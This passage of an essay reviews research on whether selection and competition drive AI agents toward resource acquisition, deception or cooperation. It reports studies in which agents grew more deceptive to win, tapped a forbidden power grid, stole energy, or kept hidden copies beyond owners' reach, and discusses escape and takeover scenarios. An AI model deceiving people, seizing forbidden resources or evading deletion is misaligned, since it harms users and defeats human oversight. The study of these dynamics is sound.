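Boudry thinks the word "deception" is a mistake here. When a moth's markings fool a bird, the genes behind the markings benefit by leaving more copies. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, the model only reproduces the patterns of deceptive people in its training data. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that companies select against deceptive models. If models that are caught leave fewer copies,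 avoiding detection preserves copies, and later versions will inherit whatever went unnoticed. His claim that the individual model neither gains nor loses from the outcome is more convincing.

The two sides also disagree about the precautionary principle, which the PNAS paper invokes in arguing that policy should address the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. But he supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He expects that some will escape eventually, leading to a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good.

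### What training selects

Eric Drexler independently reached a view much like Boudry's, that a model has no stake in its own survival. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that training differs fundamentally from natural selection. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its errors, adjusts them all slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats. This process does not involve a population whose weaker members die. It uses wrong answers to improve the model, whereas an animal that starves contributes nothing to later generations.

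Natural selection also made self-preservation a basic drive, because organisms had to survive long enough to reproduce. Training rewards a model for predicting text or completing tasks, not for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that AI systems by default show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task. They can still imitate the ambition they learned from human writing, but he thinks developers can modify a learned pattern more easily than a basic drive.

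This account of training is convincing, but people keep choosing after training ends, when developers compare finished versions, customers pick products and operators copy instructions that worked. Drexler recognises this and compares the deployment of AI systems to the breeding of domestic animals. He also warns in a footnote ("beware!") that self-preserving behaviour could still arise in several ways, including through economic pressure on AI and corporate entities.

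His own fear is that selection will produce systems that do what they were selected for and cause harm by doing it. Social media companies selected algorithms that held people's attention, and those algorithms also led to addiction and polarisation. AI systems could similarly become very good at giving people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement and independence. Ramsey and Tao, writing in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026, also hold that selfishness is not the source of the danger. Danger does not require intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

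### Between the farm and the wild

The clearest case of breeding in today's AI economy is the work of the large developers, whose staff choose the data, the tests and the versions to release. Some research that sounds closer to natural selection is also breeding, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents write new versions of themselves. The PNAS paper cites it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that the new versions succeed or fail mainly by their scores on coding tests, which people selected.

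The market for AI products works like selective breeding, with many businesses doing the selecting. Each business decides what to buy and can cancel when the bill gets too high, but nobody decides how much computing power all the agents use in total. Selection can therefore raise both the average use per agent and the total without anyone choosing either. The main restraint is that buyers usually pay for what their agents use.

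Models with published weights and agent templates shared online are closer to an ecosystem. Their original developers can't recall the copies or prevent changes to them. But someone still has to want each copy and find a machine to run it on.

How much further a system has moved toward natural selection depends on what it can do without a person. Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties: whether it can start new copies, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, whether it can modify them, whether something such as market performance selects among the resulting versions, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computing. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent can supply variation and heredity by itself, but selection is still a form of breeding as long as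 people decide which agents to run and pay for the machines.

If a bookkeeping agent could spend its earnings on a server and start a copy there without approval, it would no longer need to please its owner to multiply. It would only need to earn more than the server costs and avoid being shut down.

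## What has happened in experiments that select among AI agents?

In 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues ran simulated markets in which AI agents had to cover their own costs or disappear. Each market held 20 agents that all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Their only tool was for submitting the answer, so writing out the working helped a lot.

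Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other charged 1 unit for every token an agent generated and had no fine for wrong answers. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the same language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" to make a replacement. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew what the market rewarded.

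Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition in which they removed and copied agents at random. They reported average accuracy and tokens. The last column below follows from those averages and the payment rules.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Average gain or loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | −215 → +70 |
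| Tokens charged for | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | −209 → −60 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | No payments |

Late in the first market, the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and late in the second, "You are a silent calculator". These changes took little turnover. The first market had 20 agents and replaced an average of 0.74 a round, or about 18 over the whole run. The prompts probably changed so quickly partly because a language model rewrites a prompt in large, sensible steps, whereas most genetic mutations are small and many are harmful.

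### Why the neutral condition matters

A language model tends to change prompts in particular ways when it rewrites them. If it often adds advice about working carefully, copies will become more accurate in any market, even one that doesn't pay for accuracy. The neutral condition measures this tendency by removing and copying agents at random. This makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average, so any steady trend must come from the transmission term, the difference between parents and their copies.

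Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but if the rise is real, it would account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors. Selection still appears to have contributed to that market's rise, since its final accuracy of 94 per cent was significantly higher than the neutral condition's 67. The evidence for selection is stronger in the other market, where it worked against the upward drift: accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition's, and token use was less than half as high.

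### More money, less computing

Both markets favoured agents that kept more money, which was almost guaranteed because the experimenters removed the bankrupt agents and copied the most profitable ones. But in the second market, the agents that kept more money used about half as much computing as their ancestors. Selection there increased resource acquisition if it is measured by money, but reduced it if it is measured by computing.

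In the second market, selection favoured agents that lost money more slowly, but the average agent never broke even, which required using fewer than 100 tokens. At the starting rate of loss, the average agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round, and at the final rate, in its seventeenth.

Whether selection raises or lowers computing use depends on prices. Suppose a third market charged 1 unit per token and paid only for correct answers. A careful agent gets 94 per cent right with 443 tokens, and a terse one gets 10 per cent right with 160. If a correct answer pays 200 units, the careful agent loses an average of 255 a round and the terse one loses 140, so selection favours terseness. If it pays 1,000, the careful agent gains 497 and the terse one loses 60. The careful agent does better when a correct answer pays more than about 337 units. A prediction that selection favours resource acquisition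 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the resource and what the environment rewards.

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The agents never traded or competed for a limited supply. Each agent's earnings depended only on its own answers and tokens, so it could not take anything from another. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets with mixed incentives next.

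### Competition without a population

Two other studies put language models under competitive pressure and found more deception, but neither removed some agents and copied others.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two statements for the same election candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, said which text they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the text the majority chose. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

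These are the results of the second version. The last column gives the share of messages that a checking model flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
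| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The most striking figure in El and Zou's paper, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of social media posts. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, so more deception did not always accompany more success. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Still, the flagged share rose in five cases out of six, and the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated buyers. People who were shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

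El and Zou selected among messages rather than agents. They trained a single model on the winning messages, so there was no population in which an honest model could die out. As in blind selection, though, a model can become more misleading without planning to. If pitches that invent a product's material happen to win, training makes such inventions more likely.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a process closer to planning. Two agents bid for a contract by making claims to a client, who can't see their abilities. Afterwards an agent reads the session record, reasons about why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models in 50 scenarios. When the instructions didn't mention deception, one revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6 to 48 per cent and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood from 64 to 78 per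 cent. For a Qwen model, the win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent and the share of turns with a falsehood from 52 to 68 per cent.

Before any revision, every model told at least one falsehood in 84 per cent or more of its sessions, so competition intensified behaviour that was already common. Some agents were guided to revise towards honesty, and these could also win. Gemini won every bid with this guidance, but about 40 per cent of its turns still contained falsehoods, and it made more separate false claims per session than agents with no guidance. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether real honesty helps an agent win.

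Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent revised its instructions once and no strategy spread through a population. Since the agents saw the outcomes and reasoned about them, the results are more relevant to the single-agent argument than to the selection argument.

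### Programs that take from one another

Blind selection among programs is much older than language models. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, some programs evolved into parasites. They had lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copy of them in the shared memory. Because the parasites were shorter, they also needed less processor time to make each copy, so exploiting neighbours spread together with this efficiency. Other programs then evolved ways to capture the parasites' processor time.

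Avida, a 1990s successor to Tierra, gave each program private memory and rewarded it with extra processor time for performing logical operations that the experimenters had chosen. According to *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), complex logic evolved in Avida. Processor time was the key resource in both systems, but Tierra left programs open to exploitation by their neighbours, whereas Avida gave them more processor time for completing set tasks.

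Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared virtual computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier champions. Separate runs converged on similar general-purpose behaviour. This convergence doesn't establish that seizing memory is always a good strategy, because the method deliberately kept the best program at each of many levels of memory coverage.

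*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that selection can produce elaborate resource-gathering without goals. Its larger simulated worlds could hold more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by a tiny neural network that received no reward and could not learn during the agent's life. An agent needed water, energy and "biomass" to survive, and had to collect spare biomass to make a mutated copy of itself.

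In one typical run on a simulated beach, agents wandered out of the water, failed to find their way back, and died, leaving their biomass on land. Since total biomass was fixed, the water could support fewer and fewer agents, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In another run, agents had a compass, and after about 150,000 steps some of them began to "mine" the beach, travelling inland to eat and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps. Agents with a compass evolved mining in every beach run in worlds at least 256 cells wide, and less reliably in smaller worlds. When the experimenters allowed attacks, agents that could see killed a target in about three-quarters of their attacks, leaving the victim's resources for others to eat.

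The miners had no memory and no plan to restore the population. But the experimenters had built the link between resources and fitness into the world, where making a copy used up biomass and an agent without water died. Bejjani and colleagues therefore show what can evolve when that link holds. They do not show whether it holds for AI products, whose owners can copy a system that takes few resources as easily as one that takes many. Each agent could also carry only a limited amount, so selection could not produce an individual hoarder. A similar limit applies in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), a simulation of simple flocking creatures whose resource scores rose over the generations and then levelled off.

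### Wealth and survival among language-model agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) selected agents by their wealth. The agents use the same language model with different prompts and bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward that its own step earns. Suppose a search agent bids 10 and finds a company's accounts, and then a calculating agent bids 12 and completes an answer worth 20. The search agent ends up 2 ahead and the calculating agent 8 ahead. Every agent also pays rent. Agents with negative wealth disappear, and rich ones become the parents of new agents with slightly altered prompts.

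On a set of financial research questions, accuracy rose from 45 to 60 per cent over 30 training tasks. In a chip-design task, wealth went to the agents that repeatedly contributed to record-breaking designs. To test whether an agent with more resources would take over, Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with every tool to a population of financial agents that had one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh task and then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Having more tools did not make the generalist fitter, apparently because its prompt filled up with broad instructions while the specialists' prompts became more precise.

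This is a useful counterexample to the idea that selection on wealth must produce greedy agents. The setup favoured this result, though, because the designers paid agents only for success at the task. Each agent's bid was fixed when it was created, and it could use its wealth only to act and to stay in the population, not to buy out a rival or rent more computing power. The system also directed the variation by rewriting the prompts of bankrupt agents to correct whatever had gone wrong.

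*TerraLingua* (2026) gives language-model agents more freedom to take things. They move around a grid looking for food, can seize energy from their neighbours, and die when their own runs out. Their offspring inherit slightly changed personality traits, so Lewontin's conditions can all hold. Once, an agent announced that it was taking another 5 units from its neighbour, which took energy back in self-defence. But each agent knows how much energy it has left, and may steal because it expects to starve otherwise. If theft became more common, only a comparison with random copying could distinguish the effect of selection from that of the agents' reasoning. The main findings concern culture, such as the shared rules and plans that agents wrote down for later generations.

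Other experiments let agents die but never copy the survivors. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put groups of four agents in a world where each lost a unit of power every turn. The agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Some of the 11 models almost never tapped the grid. Others tapped it up to 36 times in a simulation, even when they had enough power to survive without it. The models evidently differ in how readily they take resources. Selection needs this kind of variation, but in this experiment taking more power did not lead to a model being copied more.

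Agents that behave very differently can also survive equally well. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for up to 15 days, with ten agents in each. Agents had to earn credits to stay alive. All ten survived in both the Claude town, where agents committed no crimes, and the Gemini town, where they committed 683. Ten GPT agents committed only two crimes but died within a week, having discussed cooperation without earning anything. If the company had copied the survivors into a new town, it would have copied the Claude and Gemini agents equally. With only one town of each kind, though, the difference could partly be luck.

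### Copying a whole model

In all these experiments with language models, new agents inherited prompts or personality traits, and the underlying model stayed the same. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a model can itself reproduce and evolve. Copying the file that holds a model's weights is easy but exact, so it produces no variation. Hintze instead used tiny models that write out a "genome", a program that trains the next model to write out the same program. Copying mistakes are mutations. In the first lineage, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the code. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one mutant passed a misspelt word in a comment to all 20 of its offspring.

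Selection improved these replicators, but a closed environment ran their training, so they did not have to find their own computing power. Teaching a successor this way would currently be far too expensive for a large language model, and Hintze expects that the computing power required would make secret copying easy to detect. An agent that reproduced like this outside the laboratory would first have to acquire a great deal of computing power, so selection would directly favour acquisition.

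### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet shown language-model agents evolving, without planning to, to gather a growing share of a resource that people or other agents also need. None has shown selection producing agents that seek resources in the stricter sense of looking for another source when someone cuts off the first.

Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be adapted to test both. Agents would sell correct answers and rent processors from a fixed supply, and their prompts would determine how many they rented. As before, they would have no information about how the market selected them. If average holdings rose well above those in a neutral condition, selection would be the likely cause. The experimenters could then close the usual supplier and see whether the evolved agents tried a different one more often than their ancestors did.

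Real markets are harder to study, although some agents already have to fund themselves. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency publication Bankless described Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that monitors its wallet and must earn enough to keep running. Bankruptcy alone would not make such agents evolve. To find out whether selection is acting on them, researchers would have to record which agents people copied, how the copies differed, and what each agent held at the time.

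## When does selection favour restraint or cooperation?

Suppose a thousand AI assistants, each working for a different person, use the same online service, which slows down when too many requests arrive at once. An assistant that floods the service with requests finishes before the others, so other people copy its settings until the service is slow for everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from a case much like this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They note that programs collecting training data for language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

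Restraint here means taking less than one could, when this benefits others but somewhat slows one's own rate of copying. An agent that uses few processors because its owner prefers low bills does not show restraint in this sense, since low use raises its fitness.

Selection can favour restraint, as it does in sterile worker ants, which spend their lives helping a queen reproduce. The biologist Martin Nowak described five mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies them to tumours. They are kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, group selection, and network reciprocity, in which cooperators do well by clustering together. In each case, enough of the benefit goes back to individuals with the same cooperative trait for the trait to persist.

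### Relatives and copies

*Evolution of Cooperation* explains the worker ants with Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. An inherited tendency to help spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier than average the recipient is to share the tendency.

Suppose half the agents in a population are helpers. A helper gives up computing power that would have made one copy of itself, and this lets its partner make three more. If agents meet at random, half of all partners are helpers. Helpers then gain a net 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 copies on average and non-helpers gain 1.5, so helping declines. Now suppose helpers meet other helpers three-quarters of the time, and non-helpers meet them only a quarter of the time. Helpers then gain 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 copies and non-helpers gain 0.75,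 so helping spreads. Relatedness (r) is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, where rb (1.5) exceeds c (1).

Selection can favour cooperation among copies of one model if they share the trait it is acting on, but identical weights don't guarantee that they do. The thousand bookkeeping agents all ran on one model, but selection acted on the system prompts their owners copied, so an agent that helped another with a different prompt would be helping a competitor. If selection acts between models instead, a model can spread by favouring its own copies over other vendors' models, provided it can recognise its copies or works mostly alongside them, as it might inside a single firm.

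Kin selection favours helping others that carry the same trait, and people don't carry it. Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI systems nepotistic. He observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that nobody would want AI to treat people the way people treat cows. He is right that kinship gives AI systems no reason to spare people. Cooperation among copies could also make things worse for people, because agents that stop bidding against each other for processors have more money left to outbid everyone else.

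### Returned favours and reputations

Dogs aren't related to people, but they have prospered because people feed and breed the ones they like. This resembles direct reciprocity, in which one party helps another that is likely to return the favour. Suppose a favour takes 1 unit of resources to give and is worth 3 units to the recipient, and two agents refuse to help anyone who has cheated them. If the chance of meeting again after each exchange is more than 1/3, they do better by continuing to help each other than by taking one favour and giving nothing back. Neither agent needs foresight, because following this fixed rule is enough.

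Two purchasing agents that deal with each other every week could meet this condition. A running copy that disappears when its task ends could not, unless other agents held its behaviour against its vendor or owner. That would be a form of indirect reciprocity, in which a reputation for helping brings more help from third parties. Software agents can escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name, but computer logs can preserve a much fuller record of behaviour than gossip does.

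In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to small populations of language-model agents playing a two-player donor game. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* as evidence that generosity can evolve through reciprocity and reputation. Willis and colleagues point out that both mechanisms are harder to apply in games with many players. If one assistant in a thousand slows down a shared service, the others can't easily retaliate by using it more without also harming each other.

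Hendrycks argues that reciprocity will protect people only while they have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and he thinks a far more capable AI system would gain as little from cooperating with us. But besides labour and advice, people supply electricity and processors, and they decide which systems to copy. Even a system much cleverer than its owner needs these things, so reciprocity could continue after people's labour and advice stop being useful. It would end once people lost control of the supply, because a system could then gain more by taking resources by force than by trading for them, as in the MIRI model.

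### Punishment and rival groups

Punishment reduces the reproductive advantage of taking resources. Suppose an agent averages 1 copy in the next period if it shows restraint, and 1.2 if it uses processors without permission and its owner doesn't notice. If the owner notices, the owner deletes it before it multiplies. Selection then favours restraint if owners notice more than one offence in six. If the agent has already placed a copy where its owner can't find it, that copy survives the deletion, so owners have to catch a larger share of offenders.

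When one agent punishes another, it loses some of its own payoff while all the others benefit, so selection may remove the punishers first. Gupta and colleagues included this loss in a simulation of ten agents fishing a shared lake. The agents follow simple rules, and strategies that earn more spread by imitation. Punishment sustained cooperation for longer, and when the experimenters disabled it at step 15, cooperation soon declined and the fish ran out. People are better placed to punish AI systems because they don't compete with those systems to be copied, but they still have to pay for monitoring.

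Competition between groups can also favour restraint. In a public goods game, four players each choose whether to keep 1 unit or put it in a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If one player keeps the unit while the other three contribute, that player ends up with 2.5 and the contributors with 1.5 each. Within a group, a player always gets more by keeping the unit, but groups of contributors do better than groups of keepers. Restraint can therefore spread if groups differ enough and the successful ones replace the others quickly enough.

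Hendrycks objects that selection between groups makes members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders, as in chimpanzee troops. He adds that all-AI groups would outcompete groups that include people, unless the people contributed something. At present people contribute as customers and as legal owners of the machines, so an all-AI group is at a disadvantage. His point about outsiders is harder to answer, because a firm whose agents share computing power fairly among themselves may, as a result, be better at taking it from other firms.

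### Imitation in small and large groups

Willis and colleagues simulated what happens when people copy whichever assistants do well. Each of 512 users had one of three language models and an instruction telling it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written strategies in words and translated them into code, so the same strategies could play thousands of games. Users played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After four games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to adopt the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more. They repeated this for 2,000 generations and ran each version of the simulation 100 times.

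The three games were the public goods game, one in which at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which players harvested a stock that regrew, like a forest. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the best.

| Game | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
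|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Collective instructions became the majority only in the shared-stock game with groups of four. Even there, some of the high welfare was due to Gemini, whose strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated every game.

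Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection, since chance is more likely to produce an all-collective group of four than one of 64. Their own check casts some doubt on this, because playing 16 games before each comparison instead of 4 should have reduced the effect of chance but hardly changed the results. Reciprocity may explain more of the difference. Many of the strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round, and one player can determine whether enough players contribute in a group of four but rarely in a group of 64.

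The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and how hard it is to switch assistants, and its players can't negotiate. It is still a good warning about the shared online service, which has many anonymous users who can't agree on a limit.

### Taking too little

Too much restraint can also harm a population. When Gupta and colleagues compared populations of rule-following agents, altruistic populations outlasted selfish ones in a lake where fish regrew slowly. In a lake where fish regrew three times as fast, selfish populations lasted longer, because some altruists caught too little and starved. Mixed populations did best there, since their agents had more varied behaviour to imitate.

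The experimenters then replaced the rules with seven language models and ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. In the slow lake, altruistic groups of the larger models lasted longer, while the smaller models failed early whatever their starting attitude. Across all seven models, however, the effect of altruism was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). In the fast lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started out selfish. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents, which fished more cautiously, typically ended around round 30.

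These language-model agents saw how their peers were doing but did not copy their strategies, so the results are better evidence about reasoning than about selection. They suggest that shared rules matter more than learning from successful neighbours. In a further test with three of the models, groups that could vote on a common rule but could not learn from peers lasted 27 rounds on average, or 38 if they started selfish. Groups that could learn from peers but not vote lasted 17.6 rounds, barely longer than the 16.2 rounds for groups that could do neither.

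Cooperation did much better in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated hunter-gatherers played by GPT-5-mini. Each run began with two agents of each of four types. Selfish agents cared only for themselves, kin-focused agents for their families, reciprocal agents for those who cared for others in return, and universal agents for everyone. Children inherited their parents' type exactly. At step 80, universal agents were still present in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4.

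The best type depended on the conditions. Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs when food was plentiful and in none of four when it was scarce. When agents couldn't see each other's types, universal agents, which help everyone, survived in all four runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that having to judge others is a disadvantage, and that universal agents avoid the mistake of shutting out an ally.

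The selfish agents failed partly because of how the simulation was designed. Newborns had little health and usually needed food from a parent, and the experimenters defined selfish agents as parents who gave none. A copied AI agent does not need a parent's care, so selfish AI agents would not have this disadvantage.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, looked at how scarcity affects cooperation. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a grid and could trade with or attack each other. Each agent used up food every turn and died if it ran out. Two games in which agents used 2 units per turn produced 11 and 12 trades. A game at 5 units produced 29, and a game at 7 units produced 8. Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure. But the 7-unit game lasted 20 turns instead of 60, so trades per turn fell only from 0.48 to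 0.40. The peak could also be chance, since there was only one game at 5 units and one at 7. No strategies passed from one game to the next, so the experiment can't show which ones scarcity would select.

### Parasites that spare their hosts

Boudry, who expects a long arms race with escaped AI systems, doubts that they would destroy humanity. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. In the decades since computer viruses appeared, defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer.

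Selection favours restraint in parasites only when it helps them spread, as when a parasite that kills its host too soon may not reach another. The parasite precedent therefore applies to AI systems that need living, working people, for instance to run power stations and replace broken machines. It applies much less to systems that can maintain themselves. People would then be competitors for land and energy rather than hosts, and a species can eliminate a competitor without harming itself.

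Boudry mentions one exception, the large mammals that people hunted to extinction in the last ice age. He replies that people were uniquely intelligent, whereas escaped AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems working for us. This answer is reasonable if the defending systems are about as capable as the escaped ones and have as much computing power. Computer viruses are weaker evidence, because people write them and most don't evolve. An arms race that nobody wins can still use up a large share of both sides' resources.

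A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness their ancestors were bred for. Escaped AI systems might likewise stay docile for a while. How long would depend on how many generations selection took to undo their training.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The most hopeful possibility is that people and AI systems come to succeed or fail together. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in PNAS that the two could become a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. If neither partner can reproduce without the other, a trait that harms the partner usually harms its owner too, so selection favours restraint.

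Selection can act on a person and an AI as a unit only if the pair has offspring that resemble it. Depending on each other is not enough. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* observes that people now rely on one another more than ever, yet societies have not become units that reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that society could easily arrange for pairs to reproduce by giving each child a device carrying algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Some pairs would then leave more descendants than others, and selection would act on the pair.

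The two partners would reproduce at very different speeds, however. An assistant might go through hundreds of versions in one human generation. A version that spread from household to household at its users' expense could take over long before selection between families had any effect. Complex cells and their partners faced similar conflicts. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) expects AI lineages that reproduce independently to need policing or sanctions to keep them aligned with people. As examples of failed control, he describes some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that began as the animals' own cells and became lineages that pass from animal to animal.

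Even in a successful merger with AI, people might lose their independence. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. He imagines firms whose routines are stored in portable AI systems, which could be copied to found new firms. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions.

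### When taking less leaves more copies

Selection favours restraint when systems that take less end up with more copies. Among AI systems, this is most likely if they deal repeatedly with a few partners they can identify, or if groups that take too much collapse before their members can move elsewhere. Between AI systems and people, it depends on whether people can see what a system takes and can withhold something it needs to multiply.

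Agents that restrain themselves in this way can still take more in total than greedy ones. Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 fish and the population grows as in Gupta and colleagues' slow lake. The largest sustainable catch is 50 fish a round, with the stock held at 500. Greedy agents might take all 1,000 fish at once and then starve. Restrained agents that start with 500 fish will catch as many in 20 rounds and still have 500 in the lake. AI systems that cooperated this well over electricity or computing power could hold more of it in the long run than greedy ones, and leave less for people.

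## Does competition between firms and states have the same effect?

Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants and never takes a resource without permission, the owners still compete. A firm whose AI earns more can buy more computing power, and a firm that falls behind may have to close. Selection then acts on the firm together with its AI, and resources can flow to the firms that gather the most.

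### Firms that survive without knowing why

Economists were debating this kind of selection among firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Critics of the standard theory of the firm objected that real managers lack the information they would need to maximise profits. Alchian replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists can often predict what firms will look like without assuming that managers know which choices will maximise profits, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

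He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the stations moved to another road, the travellers stranded on it could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed route.

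A firm's long survival is weak evidence that its methods are good. It only has to make a profit, which it can do with poor methods if its rivals' are worse. It may also have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

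Selection among firms also needs heredity. Alchian thought imitation supplied it, since firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) gave this role to routines, the settled ways a firm sets prices, hires people or orders stock. Profitable firms expand, which spreads their routines, while unprofitable firms search for better ones. In a firm that uses AI, one routine might be a rule about which decisions the AI can make without approval.

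In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that a business that happens to act like a profit maximiser will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). In Nelson and Winter's later model, selection favours profit maximisers when prices are fixed. But Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, and which firm is most profitable can depend on those prices. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.

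Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms that maximise the expected value of their owners' dividends. Such a firm keeps its reserves below some limit and pays out the rest, so sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. Firms that keep more have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Selection can therefore favour larger reserves than would be best for the owners, even if no manager wants to hoard.

### Which investors end up with the money?

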